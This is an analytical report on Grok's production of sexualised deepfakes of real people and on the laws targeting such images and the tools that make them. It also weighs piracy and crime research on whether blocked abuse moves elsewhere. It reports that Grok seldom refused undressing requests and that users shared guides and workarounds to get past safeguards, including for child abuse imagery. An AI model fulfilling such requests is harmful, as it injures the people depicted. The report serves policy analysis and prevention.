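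A vision-language model (an AI system that reads both text and pictures) flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for and received an intimate image of a real person. One researcher checked them all and rejected 42 per cent. The remaining 1,526 make up 3.05 per cent of the conversations with images, or 2.94 per cent without the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture. The team used a single checker to limit how many people had to look at the material, so the result depends on one person's sense of what counts as intimate. When three researchers labelled a test set of 200 conversations, they agreed substantially but not completely.

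In 60 per cent of the conversations, users asked for more revealing clothing, in 54 per cent for a sexualised outfit, and in 42 per cent for the removal of clothing or more nudity. Three-quarters of the conversations combined at least two kinds of change. A filter that looks only for explicit words would miss many of these requests, because an edit can seem harmless unless the system checks it together with the photograph and the earlier requests.

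About 86 per cent of the conversations targeted one person, and 81 per cent of the targets looked feminine. The model classed 25 per cent of targets as content creators, 24 per cent as celebrities and 23 per cent as private individuals. These last three figures are unreliable, because two researchers checked a sample and found that the model had assigned the right public role only 52 per cent of the time. It often confused private individuals with content creators.

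The 3 per cent figure is not comparable with the 53 per cent that AI Forensics found in December. AI Forensics counted anyone in minimal attire, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests about real people that Grok had fulfilled. Their sample also began after both January restrictions, and they say they cannot tell whether the rate had risen or fallen. The study gives no compliance rate either, because it started from conversations in which Grok had produced a picture and so left out outright refusals.

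Three per cent could still be a large number of images. It would be nearly 15,000 a day at the surge's average of about 490,000, and about 1,000 a day at the rate before Musk's post, which was about 35,000. Fontana and colleagues capped how many conversations they collected, so their sample does not show the total for March.

A small group of users accounted for much of the abuse. The 1,526 cases came from 839 people, about 4 per cent of those who requested images, and nine of them were responsible for a fifth of the cases. Permanently suspending each user after their first case would have prevented 687 cases (45 per cent), if none had come back. By then image generation through Grok's account was supposed to be limited to subscribers, so X should have had payment details for most of these people.

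### What was still online in June

In June 2026, the technology magazine WIRED found dozens of sexualised deepfakes of celebrities and an American congresswoman on Grok's website, as Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports. Guides to bypassing Grok's limits were circulating openly. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) adds that xAI removed the links WIRED had found.

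InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that some of the images and videos were stylised and others looked photographic, and that Canada's privacy commissioner had so far seen no evidence that the new limits worked. WIRED's discovery shows that neither the filters nor the moderation was reliable. But dozens of examples give little indication of volume, and an image online in June may have been made earlier.

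In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. X replied that people who tried to make sexual images of minors had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that it had acted promptly to tighten them (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). On 9 January, after 15 minutes of searching, CIR found two workarounds that people were using to make abuse images of children. But the wave of December and January did not depend on workarounds, since AI Forensics found that simple requests were enough.

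### Whether blocked users went elsewhere

Within about a week, X cut most users off from a tool that had been producing hundreds of thousands of sexualised images a day. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether abuse moves elsewhere when a hosted service restricts it. But nobody appears to have published data on where those users went, so we cannot use this case to estimate d, the share of blocked attempts that succeed elsewhere.

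For someone who met the paywall on X on 9 January, the easiest alternative was the same company's Grok app or website, where they could make a more explicit picture for free. A fall in public images on X therefore does not show that people made fewer images with Grok. Counts of images from the app and website before and after each restriction would show how much of the traffic moved there, but xAI does not appear to have released any.

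*From Celebrities to Anyone* studied a 4chan board for sexual image requests from 27 January to 8 March, just after the restrictions. Open-weight models dominated. Alibaba's Wan, for example, accounted for 66.5 per cent of the videos. The study found only a few cases of people getting round the rules of general-purpose services. It has no data from before the restrictions, so it cannot show whether former Grok users had moved to the board.

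The researchers identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes on the 4chan board in 41 days, an average of fewer than 600 a day. During the surge, Grok posted about 24,000 sexualised images of women every three hours, even on the cautious estimate by Conger and colleagues. If one in twenty of those images had moved to the board, it would have received about 10,000 a day. Most of Grok's users evidently did not continue at the same rate there. They may have moved to private apps, where outsiders could not see them, or they may have stopped. The comparison is also inexact, because the 4chan material was explicit while many of the images on X were bikini pictures.

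Researchers can study whether abuse moves elsewhere after a shutdown. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tracked activity on other forums when MrDeepFakes closed, but their data end in September 2025. For Grok, X and xAI hold the useful records. Fontana and colleagues applied for access to X's data under European rules in late 2025, and X declined. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, says that X also blocked research by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch. He adds that non-consensual AI-generated sexual images are a problem on X well beyond Grok, so a user whom Grok refused may not have had to leave X to find an alternative.

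### What a closed model leaves to its operator

Keeping weights private lets a company prevent abuse but does not oblige it to. If b, the share of attempts that get past a service's own safeguards, is 0.95, the service can prevent at most 5 per cent of the abuse, even if nobody it refuses succeeds elsewhere. For bikini pictures of adults, b on X seems to have been close to 1 in late December. Supporters of open weights can fairly cite Grok as evidence that a closed model is not necessarily safe.

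The Grok case is poor evidence that restriction only moves abuse elsewhere, though. That claim is about what happens when a service refuses people, and Grok was producing these images because it seldom refused. CIR notes that abuse at scale was far less visible on ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana, which had basic safeguards. X's output changed sharply once the company acted, which suggests that much of the January material was preventable on that service.

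Another advantage of hosting is that the company can log requests and report abuse, but this protects people only if investigators can identify who made the requests. xAI sends tips about AI-generated CSAM to the CyberTipline. According to Harrison Dupré, the centre that runs the CyberTipline says xAI almost always leaves out key information, which makes more than 90 per cent of its referrals useless.

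### Ease of use and an audience

Open-weight models and dedicated apps could undress someone in a photograph before Grok could. Fontana and colleagues describe the older process as four steps: find a tool, obtain a photograph, generate the image in private, then post it. Grok reduced these to one reply beneath the victim's own post. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told Conger and colleagues that earlier tools never had Grok's "distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform".

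The public setting probably increased the number of attempts as well as their success. People could see others' requests succeed and copy them. More than half the requests that CIR collected in one hour on 7 January contained similar or repeated wording. CIR's keyword search favoured such requests, but the repetition is still consistent with a craze that drew in people who had never looked for an undressing tool. After a refusal, someone who joins in with a short reply is less likely to install an open-weight model than someone who came looking for pornography, so d was probably lower for these casual users than for 4chan regulars.

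The audience also contributes to the harm. A man who wants to humiliate a woman in front of her followers gains little from a picture on his own computer. He can make one with another generator and post it himself, but that takes more effort and puts his name on the post. Another generator that produces the same image is therefore not always an equal substitute for this kind of abuse.

People who regularly make explicit videos favour particular open-weight models. Kamachee and colleagues compared how often ten such models came up in explicit AI communities and other AI communities on Reddit in 2025. Wan had 40 per cent of the search hits in the explicit communities and 16 per cent in the others, a ratio of about 2.5. The ratio for Stable Video Diffusion was 1.9.

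People who run a model at home need advice on installing and adapting it, whereas Grok's users only had to type a reply. Counts of online discussion will therefore tend to understate abuse of Grok.

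## Laws on images, tools and suppliers

When X stopped Grok from undressing people in images, users it refused could still open another program. A law can make it a crime to publish a fake nude of a classmate, whether the picture came from Grok, Stable Diffusion, Photoshop or any other program.

A law of this kind reduces the number of attempts, whereas a filter only blocks some of the attempts on one service. Suppose it deters a share s of would-be abusers, whichever tool they would have used. The total becomes

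(1−s)N[b + (1−b)d].

In the earlier example with d at 0.95, filters prevent only 45 of 1,000 cases. A law that deters a fifth of attempts would prevent another 191 of the remaining 955, and it would cut the remaining cases by a fifth whatever the value of d. Nobody has measured s, the share of attempts deterred, and it is probably small among people who do not expect to be identified.

Khurana, who defended the release of Stable Diffusion, wanted the law to punish abusers rather than restrict the tool. In addition to banning the publication of intimate images, legislators have since banned tools made to produce them, and Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the company that supplied the generator.

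### Publishing an image: the Take It Down Act

The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* became law on 19 May 2025. It creates new crimes and places new duties on online platforms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*.

The main crime is knowingly publishing an intimate image of an identifiable person online without that person's consent. The Act includes "digital forgeries", meaning images made with AI or any other software that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic ones. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also show three things:

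- The victim had not voluntarily exposed what the image depicts in a public or commercial setting.
- The image is not a matter of public concern.
- The publisher intended harm or caused it.

Someone who posts a fake as a joke can be guilty even if the only harm to the victim is psychological. When the victim is a child, prosecutors must prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child.

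Making an image is not a crime under this Act. A man who generates a fake nude of a neighbour and keeps it to himself has not broken it, but he faces up to 18 months in prison if he threatens to publish the picture to frighten or extort her. The Act also doesn't cover an obvious cartoon, however humiliating. The developer of an open-weight model is not liable, because it doesn't publish pictures of anyone. xAI's position is less clear because Grok's own account posted the images on X, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the company published them knowingly.

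The platform duties took effect a year after the criminal provisions. A site or app that mainly carries users' content must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The victim must sign the request, identify the image and state a good-faith belief that it was published without consent. The duties cover images but not models, so Hugging Face might have to delete a sample picture from a model's page but could leave the model online.

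The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duties. FTC (2026) announced the start of enforcement on 19 May and opened a website for complaints. The next day it sent warning letters to a dozen undressing sites, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). In its template for the letters, the FTC (2026) told each recipient that it appeared to lack a removal process and could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, but that the agency had made no formal finding. In September the FTC published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) for victims whose removal requests a platform had ignored for more than 48 hours.

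An undressing site could probably satisfy the removal rules by adding a request form, and keep making pictures. If it delivers them privately to customers, it may have nothing on its pages to remove. The FTC also reminded the sites of its general power to act against unfair business practices, which might let it challenge the service itself.

### Making or supplying a tool: the United Kingdom

British law already makes it a crime to create, possess or share AI-generated CSAM. But a model fine-tuned on abuse images was itself legal, a gap that the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) is meant to close. The UK government's factsheet on these measures, also titled *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes offenders who adapt ordinary models and sell them at a significant profit. It also reports that the Internet Watch Foundation found one web page with links to models of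 128 named victims.

The Act makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" for creating child abuse images. A thing can be a program, an electronic file or a service, so the offence covers model weights as well as websites. The maximum sentence is five years, and prosecutors need not prove that the accused ever generated an image. People charged with possession or supply have a defence if they prove that they did not know what the thing was and had no reason to suspect it.

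A general-purpose open-weight model probably falls outside this offence. The words "made or adapted for use" concern the purpose a tool was built for, and many tools that could produce abuse images were built for something else. The government says in a factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and targets people who optimise models for abuse. The factsheet does not bind a court, but this reading fits the text.

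Hosting sites are not guilty of storing a user's upload if they did not know what it was and removed it promptly once they found out. This gives Hugging Face and Civitai a strong reason to act on reports, but little reason to search for such models themselves.

The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April, but only some provisions started on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The version of the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) stored in late August still marked the offence as not in force.

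A separate offence against nudification tools started on 29 June. Under section 99 of the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), anyone who makes, adapts or supplies a generator of fake intimate images can go to prison for up to three years. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the accused was providing the tool for that use, so a disclaimer gives the owner of an undressing app little protection. Suppliers have a defence if they can prove they took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use.

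The developer of a general image editor could argue that no reasonable person would see it as an undressing tool, but that argument would be harder for someone who fine-tunes the same editor for nudity and advertises the result. The courts will also have to decide whether a filter that anyone can switch off counts as a reasonable step.

Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* describes two further risks for companies under the Act: a new offence of supplying a chatbot that produces certain prohibited content, and a wider rule that makes a company liable for crimes its senior managers commit within their authority.

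### Nudification systems in the European Union

The European Union amended its AI Act six months after the Grok wave. The amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bans the supply or use of AI systems that generate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate CSAM. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* dates the amendment's entry into force to 27 July 2026, but the bans applied only from 2 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. Regulators have therefore had almost no time to enforce them.

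A supplier breaks the rule if its system is intended to produce such images. A supplier whose system has another purpose can also break the rule if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification. The regulation's preamble lists data cleaning, refusal training, filters and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

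When people get around the safeguards, the supplier must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it released the system. The preamble mentions open-source releases in this context, so legislators seem to have expected the ban to cover some of these releases but to require less of developers that cannot recall their files.

Under these rules, a company that published a model like the first Stable Diffusion today would take a considerable risk. That model's training data contained explicit images, and switching off its filter is hardly a significant modification. Black Forest Labs would have a better defence for FLUX.2 because it trained safeguards into the weights. Much depends on whether fine-tuning counts as a significant modification. It changes the model, but a user can also download an add-on that somebody else has trained. If fine-tuning doesn't count, developers would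 need safeguards that survive it, which researchers have achieved only within limits.

A developer that publishes only weights might also argue that it has not supplied a "system". The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists AI systems and general-purpose models separately. The preamble's reference to open-source releases weakens this argument but does not settle it, because an open-source release can include a complete working system as well as weights.

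The ban excludes partly nude pictures that leave intimate parts covered, so it would not have applied to many of the bikini images on X behind the public anger over Grok.

### Suing the supplier: Arkansas Act 827

Arkansas enacted the broadest of these laws on 17 April 2025. The Arkansas General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Deepfake Visual Material of a Sexual Nature* (2025), or Act 827, makes it a crime to knowingly create a realistic fake nude or sexual image of an identifiable person without consent, even if the creator never shows it to anyone. A first offence is a misdemeanour, and any later offence is a felony.

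The attorney general can also sue the "provider or developer" of the technology used to commit this crime. The state must show that a prompt-based generator substantially or entirely made the image and that the supplier lacked reasonable safeguards. It does not have to show that the supplier intended or knew of the abuse. The Act has no exception for open weights, so it covers general-purpose open-weight models.

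The Act does not define reasonable safeguards. Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers who publish capable video generators without effective data filtering or sufficient post-training safeguards "foreseeably contribute to mitigatable downstream harm". A court that accepted this could find such a developer's safeguards unreasonable. It would still have to decide who in the supply chain counts as the supplier, and whether safeguards had to be in place when the developer published the weights or when the abuser made the picture, by which time someone may have removed them.

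Victims can also sue suppliers, and the clause that allows this has no safeguards condition. Read literally, it could make even the most careful developer pay damages, including punitive damages. A court might read the safeguards condition into that clause, but developers cannot count on it. The Utah Legislature chose a clearer rule in a 2026 bill, HB 276, which protects generation services from liability if they implement reasonable safeguards and meet the bill's other conditions.

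It is unclear whether the Arkansas attorney general has sued anyone under Act 827. To win, the state would have to prove which generator made the picture. A hosted service may have logged the request, so the Act may be easier to enforce against such services than against developers of open-weight models.

### Private users and foreign developers

The table compares whom each law can reach, on the most natural reading of its text.

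| Law | Someone who makes an adult fake at home and shows nobody | Developer of a general-purpose open-weight model | Operator of an undressing site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | No | No | For images published on the site |
| UK offence on child abuse image generators | No | Probably not | If the tool is made or adapted for images of children |
| UK offence on nudification tools | Only for making, adapting or supplying a tool | Probably not | Yes |
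| EU ban | No | Possibly, if safeguards are inadequate | Yes |
| Arkansas Act 827 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The EU ban does not cover home users because the AI Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional use. National criminal law may still apply.

Even where private creation is a crime, police rarely learn of it unless the person shares the picture or officers search the person's devices for another reason. The British Act also lets border officers make a traveller unlock a phone if they reasonably suspect it holds CSAM. Their scan takes about 15 seconds but finds only images already in a police database, so it would miss a newly generated picture or a model.

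Punishment works better when the tool is also restricted, though advocates of openness present the two as alternatives. A host can keep records that identify an offender, and getting round a safeguard is evidence of intent. Kamachee and colleagues make the second point when they say that one benefit of safeguards is to enable laws against deliberate circumvention. They also note that many perpetrators are minors. The threat of prison seems a poor remedy for them, but making the tool harder to misuse may stop a 14-year-old who has never thought about the criminal law.

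A law can cover foreign developers but still be hard to enforce against them. The AI Act applies to any company that places a system on the EU market, wherever it is based. The British tool offences cover acts abroad by British nationals and companies. A foreign firm that supplies British users might also commit an offence in Britain, but prosecutors would need its cooperation or that of its government. An American court would need jurisdiction over a foreign developer and a way to collect any money it awarded. Alibaba, which makes the video model Wan, has business and assets outside China that a court might reach, but an anonymous person who uploads a variant of Wan probably does not.

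Regulators may do better to pressure the companies that such a person depends on, including hosting sites and payment processors. Without that pressure, a law on suppliers can itself move abuse elsewhere. If Arkansas persuaded every American developer to add strong safeguards, users could still download a less protected model from abroad, and d would stay high. The state's ban on creating the images would still apply to its residents whichever model they used.

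### Objections and replies

Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, calls NCII a serious harm but the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". Platforms' incentives support her concern. A platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith is immune from liability, while one that leaves up an unlawful picture risks a $53,088 penalty. If ignoring a request carries even a 1 per cent chance of that penalty, the expected cost is about $531, far more than most posts are worth to the platform. The Act gives the person who posted the picture no appeal and sets no specific penalty for false requests. Its criminal provisions exempt matters of public concern, but its removal duties contain no such exemption.

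Supporters can answer that 48 hours is a long time for a victim whose picture is spreading, and that the signed statement should discourage some false requests. The FTC can penalise a platform only for failing to "reasonably comply", so a platform that rejects an obviously bogus request has a defence. But the Act gives users no way to get lawful pictures restored, which weakens these replies. The European Union defends its own ban as closely tailored, since it covers only realistic images of identifiable people made without their consent, and not cartoons or non-realistic art.

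Vague duties of care are a greater risk for small and academic developers than for large companies. A large company can pay lawyers to argue about "reasonable safeguards", but a university group may decide not to publish its model. That would be a loss. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge the benefits of open weights and think developers can reduce the harm substantially without a ban on powerful open models. The EU text partly addresses the concern by requiring only measures that are reasonable for the particular system, as does Utah's bill by including a safe harbour. Act 827 makes no such allowance. Ireland supported the European ban but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences, according to the member states' comments in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

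A law that requires safeguards can also conflict with laws that may make it a crime to test a model for CSAM. Arkansas addressed this conflict five days after it enacted Act 827. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Bill to expand criminal offences* reports that the state's new ban on possessing realistic computer-generated CSAM exempts good-faith AI safety evaluations. But the Arkansas General Assembly's *HB1877* (2025) defines adversarial testing as work done "in collaboration with an artificial intelligence developer", which may exclude outsiders who test without the developer's help.

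Britain's new offence on child abuse image generators has defences for criminal investigations, the intelligence services and the communications regulator Ofcom, but no general defence for researchers. The government's answer is another provision of the Act, which lets a minister permit chosen organisations to possess such generators for testing. The EU allows testing for compliance with its CSAM ban where national law recognises a defence for it, so testers' legal position may differ between countries.

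Testing for fake nudes of adults is much easier to do lawfully. Act 827 has no testing exemption, but the crime it defines requires an identifiable person who has not consented, so testers can use volunteers or, as AI Forensics did on Hugging Face, invented people.

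## Does blocking one route reduce the total?

Restricting one model closes only one route to abusive images, so how much it reduces the total depends on d, the share of blocked attempts that succeed elsewhere. Nobody has measured d for image generators. The closest evidence comes from other fields, such as film piracy and burglary, where researchers have studied whether people who were blocked went elsewhere.

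### The reply to the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument

Kamachee and colleagues dispute the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument that safeguards on the next video model protect nobody because abusers will use an existing model such as Alibaba's Wan. They argue that added effort turns away casual users, many of whom are minors, and that the first widely available tools shape what later users and developers expect. They also think that safeguards make it easier to take legal action against people who deliberately evade them.

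The claim about added effort has much more evidence behind it than the claim about minors. Kamachee and colleagues support the first with studies of online piracy that measure how people respond. For the second, they cite an article on deepfake bullying among students, which helps to establish who makes the images, but they assume that friction deters these users. A teenager without money or a powerful computer may give up quickly, but others may have more spare time than most adults and a friend who knows which app to use.

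The claim about early choices has some support. LAION released its image collection in March 2022, researchers found CSAM in it in December 2023, and LAION published a cleaned version in August 2024. By then, developers had been training models on the original for more than two years, and people still use some of those models. The protest over Stable Diffusion 2.0 also fits the claim, because users were angry at losing something the first version had given them three months earlier.

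Piracy offers a similar example. *Piracy Landscape Study* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2020), a review for the US Patent and Trademark Office, reports that after the television network NBC took its programmes off iTunes in 2007, piracy of them rose by 12 per cent relative to other networks' programmes. When NBC put them back, piracy fell by only 7 to 8 per cent, so some viewers apparently kept the habit. None of this evidence shows that an early release changes what people consider acceptable. LAION's original collection stayed in use because developers had copies of it, a simpler explanation than a change in norms.

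The claim about punishment is mostly an assumption, since nobody appears to have tested whether treating evasion as evidence of intent leads to more convictions or fewer offences. Kamachee and colleagues support it by citing the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines, which set out principles and predate these image generators.

Anti-piracy laws suggest how far the fear of punishment can change behaviour. Danaher and colleagues report that a French law letting copyright owners monitor and penalise pirates raised digital music sales there by 22 to 25 per cent relative to other countries. Sales began to rise while parliament was still debating the law, when publicity made people aware of it. A Swedish law raised music sales by 36 per cent for six months, but sales fell back once people noticed that enforcement was lax. The threat of prosecution for making NCII might lose its effect in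 the same way if few cases reached court.

Kamachee and colleagues also expect safeguards to reduce accidental harm, in which users get explicit images they never wanted. The experiment by Friedrich and colleagues offers little support for this, because harmless prompts rarely produced unsafe images even without filtering.

### Evidence from online piracy

According to Kamachee and colleagues, removing links to pirated content from search results raises legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent. They cite a 2023 memo from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, but its discussion of search links gives only one figure, "more than 14 percent", from a study of e-books. The source of the 11 per cent is unclear.

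The original study, *Can Private Copyright Protection Be Effective?* (Reimers, 2016), examined books whose pirated copies a private company had begun to track down. It used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in sales of these protected titles with the change in sales of unprotected titles over the same period. The data covered 653 titles from 2010 to 2014. E-book sales of the protected titles rose by more than 14 per cent, while sales in other formats did not change.

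Kamachee and colleagues describe the intervention a little too narrowly. The company had links removed from search results and also sent takedown notices to the sites that stored pirated copies, so the 14 per cent increase reflects both. But Reimers also found that most of the increase came from preventing casual infringement and very little came from stopping professional pirates, which supports Kamachee and colleagues' main point more directly than the percentage does.

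A rise in legal sales does not show how much piracy fell. If a book sells 1,000 copies, a 14 per cent rise means 140 more buyers. That would be 28 per cent of the people pirating it if there were 500, but 2.8 per cent if there were 5,000. Some people may also have stopped trying to pirate the book without buying it. The study therefore shows that friction affected behaviour, but it does not provide a value for d.

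Sivan, Smith and Telang, in *Do Search Engines Influence Media Piracy?*, came closer to measuring it with a randomised experiment. They built a search engine, asked people to choose a film to watch, and gave them a $20 prepaid card. Participants could keep the film and any money left over. Some saw ordinary search results, some saw results with pirate links promoted, and others saw results with legal links promoted and no pirate links on the first page. 235 people completed the task.

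With ordinary search results, 80 per cent of participants obtained the film legally. The share fell to 56 per cent when the researchers promoted pirate links and rose to 94.4 per cent when they promoted legal ones. Promoting legal links therefore cut the share who pirated from 20 to 5.6 per cent, although pirate links were still available on later pages. People whose first search suggested they wanted a pirated copy also became less likely to get one.

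The $20 card removed much of the usual motive for piracy, avoiding payment. Sivan and colleagues say their experiment measures differences between the groups, not how common piracy is. They got consistent results when they paid another set of participants only $1.50, so the card probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

British courts provided a larger test when they ordered internet providers to block piracy sites. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, studied three rounds of blocking by providers that together had 98 per cent of the market. The blocks closed only the usual routes to the pirated files, which stayed online. The researchers followed a large panel of internet users and tested whether heavy users of the blocked sites changed their behaviour more than people who had rarely or never used them.

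| Year | Sites blocked | What users of those sites did |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1 (The Pirate Bay) | Moved to other piracy sites or disguised their location to get round the block; no increase in legal viewing |
| 2013 | 19 | Pirated less; visits to paid streaming sites rose by 8 per cent |
| 2014 | 53 | Pirated less; use of paid streaming sites rose by 7 to 12 per cent |

The displacement claim fits the first block but not the later ones, after which total piracy fell even though anyone could still have found another site. Danaher and colleagues attribute this to the effort of searching and learning. Most users of a single blocked site already know another, but when dozens disappear, fewer people know one that works and that they trust not to infect their computer, and some settle for a legal service.

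Results from other countries fit this explanation. The *Piracy Landscape Study* reports that a Dutch block on The Pirate Bay caused no lasting fall in piracy. After the authorities closed a popular German site that linked to pirated films, its users went to other sites and many new ones appeared. By contrast, the closure of Megaupload, which stored the files themselves, raised the digital revenues of large film studios by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent.

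Much of this research comes from the same group at Carnegie Mellon University. In an earlier version of the British study, Danaher, Smith and Telang (2018) disclosed that the university's entertainment research centre receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, and stated that nobody outside had oversight or editorial control. The film industry would welcome evidence that blocking works, but the same researchers reported that blocking The Pirate Bay alone had failed, and their explanation accounts for both results.

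### How far the piracy evidence carries

One person who copies a film can supply everyone else, just as one skilled user can strip the safeguards from a model or build an undressing app for thousands of people. Blocking 53 sites still reduced piracy, which suggests that obstacles to access can help even when one person can supply many, because people still have to find the copy or tool and trust it.

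The market for sexual deepfakes seems to work similarly. Kamachee and colleagues cite findings by the research company Graphika that spam links to synthetic NCII services rose by more than 2,000 per cent from the start of 2023, and that 52 Telegram groups that gave access to them had at least a million users. The number of users shows how widely a packaged tool can spread. The spam suggests that many customers would not have found the services on their own, since sellers would otherwise have little reason to advertise so heavily.

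The comparison is also weaker because there is no lawful version of a fake nude of a classmate. Someone who cannot find a pirated film can pay for a legal copy, and the British study measured this switch. An image of an invented adult might satisfy someone who wants any explicit picture, but not someone who wants to humiliate a particular woman. He can only give up or keep looking, and we can't infer from the piracy studies which he would do.

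Blocks also hinder piracy repeatedly, because a viewer needs a new file for every film. But someone who has installed an open-weight image model can use it on any number of victims without searching again, so measures that make models harder to find will do almost nothing about people who already have one.

### Evidence from crime prevention

Critics of locks, street lighting and security cameras often say that burglars just go to the next street, so criminologists have long studied this effect, called displacement. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures, which together contained 574 checks for side effects. It found displacement in 26 per cent of the checks. In 27 per cent, crime also fell in places or among targets that the measure did not cover, an effect called diffusion of benefits.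 Where displacement occurred, it was smaller on average than the reduction in crime.

The 26 per cent is the share of checks in which some displacement appeared, not the share of crimes that moved, so it is not an estimate of d. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing adds that reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, and recommends using the numbers only as a general guide. The review does, however, contradict the view that displacement is inevitable and complete.

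Interviews with offenders address the question more directly. Bennett and Wright asked burglars in the 1980s what they did when something prevented an offence, and 43 per cent said they would look for another opportunity. Some took the setback as bad luck and committed no more crimes that day. If the answers were honest, d for those burglars was at most 0.43 in the short term, since not everyone who looks for another target succeeds. But the burglars may have had reasons to play down their persistence, and they may have tried again the following week.

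This research applies less well to image models than the piracy research does. Most of it concerns movement between places, where distance makes the alternative less attractive. Criminologists have studied changes of method, which they call tactical displacement, much less. Someone whose request ChatGPT refuses can try Grok without travelling. People can also send thousands of strangers a model file that can make abusive images, whereas a burglar cannot pass on the skill of defeating a new lock that way.

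Diffusion of benefits could still happen online. The *Piracy Landscape Study* reports that some other piracy services shut down voluntarily after American authorities closed Megaupload. An undressing service might do the same after a competitor is prosecuted, particularly if both use the same payment company.

### Cases in which abuse moved

Direct evidence also supports the displacement claim. In February 2018, Reddit banned a community of more than 90,000 subscribers that swapped celebrities' faces into pornography. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that many members moved to MrDeepFakes, a site that combined a library of fake videos with a forum for technical help. The new site was better suited to abuse than the old one. Nobody seems to have counted how many members moved.

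Ding and colleagues argue that efforts against NCII keep failing because each one removes a single image, model or app and another soon replaces it. They used more than a hundred sources to map the technologies involved, which they sorted into 11 categories by role.

| Role | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets; generative models; the apps and websites through which people use them |
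| Distribution | Channels for sharing the images |
| Spread and discovery | Deepfake communities; search engines; advertising platforms; app stores |
| Infrastructure | Developer platforms; critical service providers |
| Making money | Payment processors |

Image models are only part of one row of the map, and an abuser refused by one model can switch to another model or an app in the same row. Some of the other categories contain far fewer companies, and many routes depend on them. When payment processors pressured Civitai, the site removed tens of thousands of models in a few days. A search engine that stopped showing undressing apps would make many of them harder to find at once, much as the later British blocks did for piracy sites.

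But the map describes which technologies exist and how they connect, not how many people move between them, so it can't show whether d is 0.3 or 0.9. Ding and colleagues ask researchers to study the ripple effects of different interventions.

In May 2026, 4chan abruptly closed a board where users requested sexual images of other people, and American platforms became legally required to remove such images when victims ask. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn*, written with the American Sunlight Project and published in September, reports that interest in making images privately then grew on the site's technology board.

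The researchers searched for 41 terms related to AI image-making and found more than 36,000 posts between 20 May and 8 September. Activity increased in late June and peaked in early August. Users shared dozens of guides to AI tools, most of which covered running them on a personal computer. The guides rarely mentioned intimate images of real people, but the replies often came from users who wanted to make such images.

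This is reasonable evidence that some people turned to private production, but much weaker evidence of how many did. The posts average about 320 a day and include discussion of harmless uses, and Open Measures attributes only part of the increase to people interested in NCII. The closure and the new legal duty also came in the same month, so their effects on the counts cannot be separated, and new models may have prompted some of the discussion. The most important limitation is that the search could find only people who kept going, because anyone who gave up when the board closed would have left no posts.

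On a board for requests, a person with no technical skill can get an image by asking someone who has it. After the closure, that person had to find another supplier, learn to use the software or stop. Learning is harder than asking, so probably not everyone who used to make requests learned to use the software.

An image that its maker keeps private also does less harm than one posted on a public board. Criminologists call a shift to a less serious offence benign displacement. The displacement formula counts both images equally, so it would understate the benefit of the closure. That benefit could disappear later, because the maker can still publish the image or use it to threaten someone.

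### Marginal risk

Defenders of an open release usually argue that its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what existing tools allow, is low. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to test such claims. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other people adapt.) They ask anyone assessing a release to work through six steps:

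1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Assess the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, compared with closed models and older technology.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

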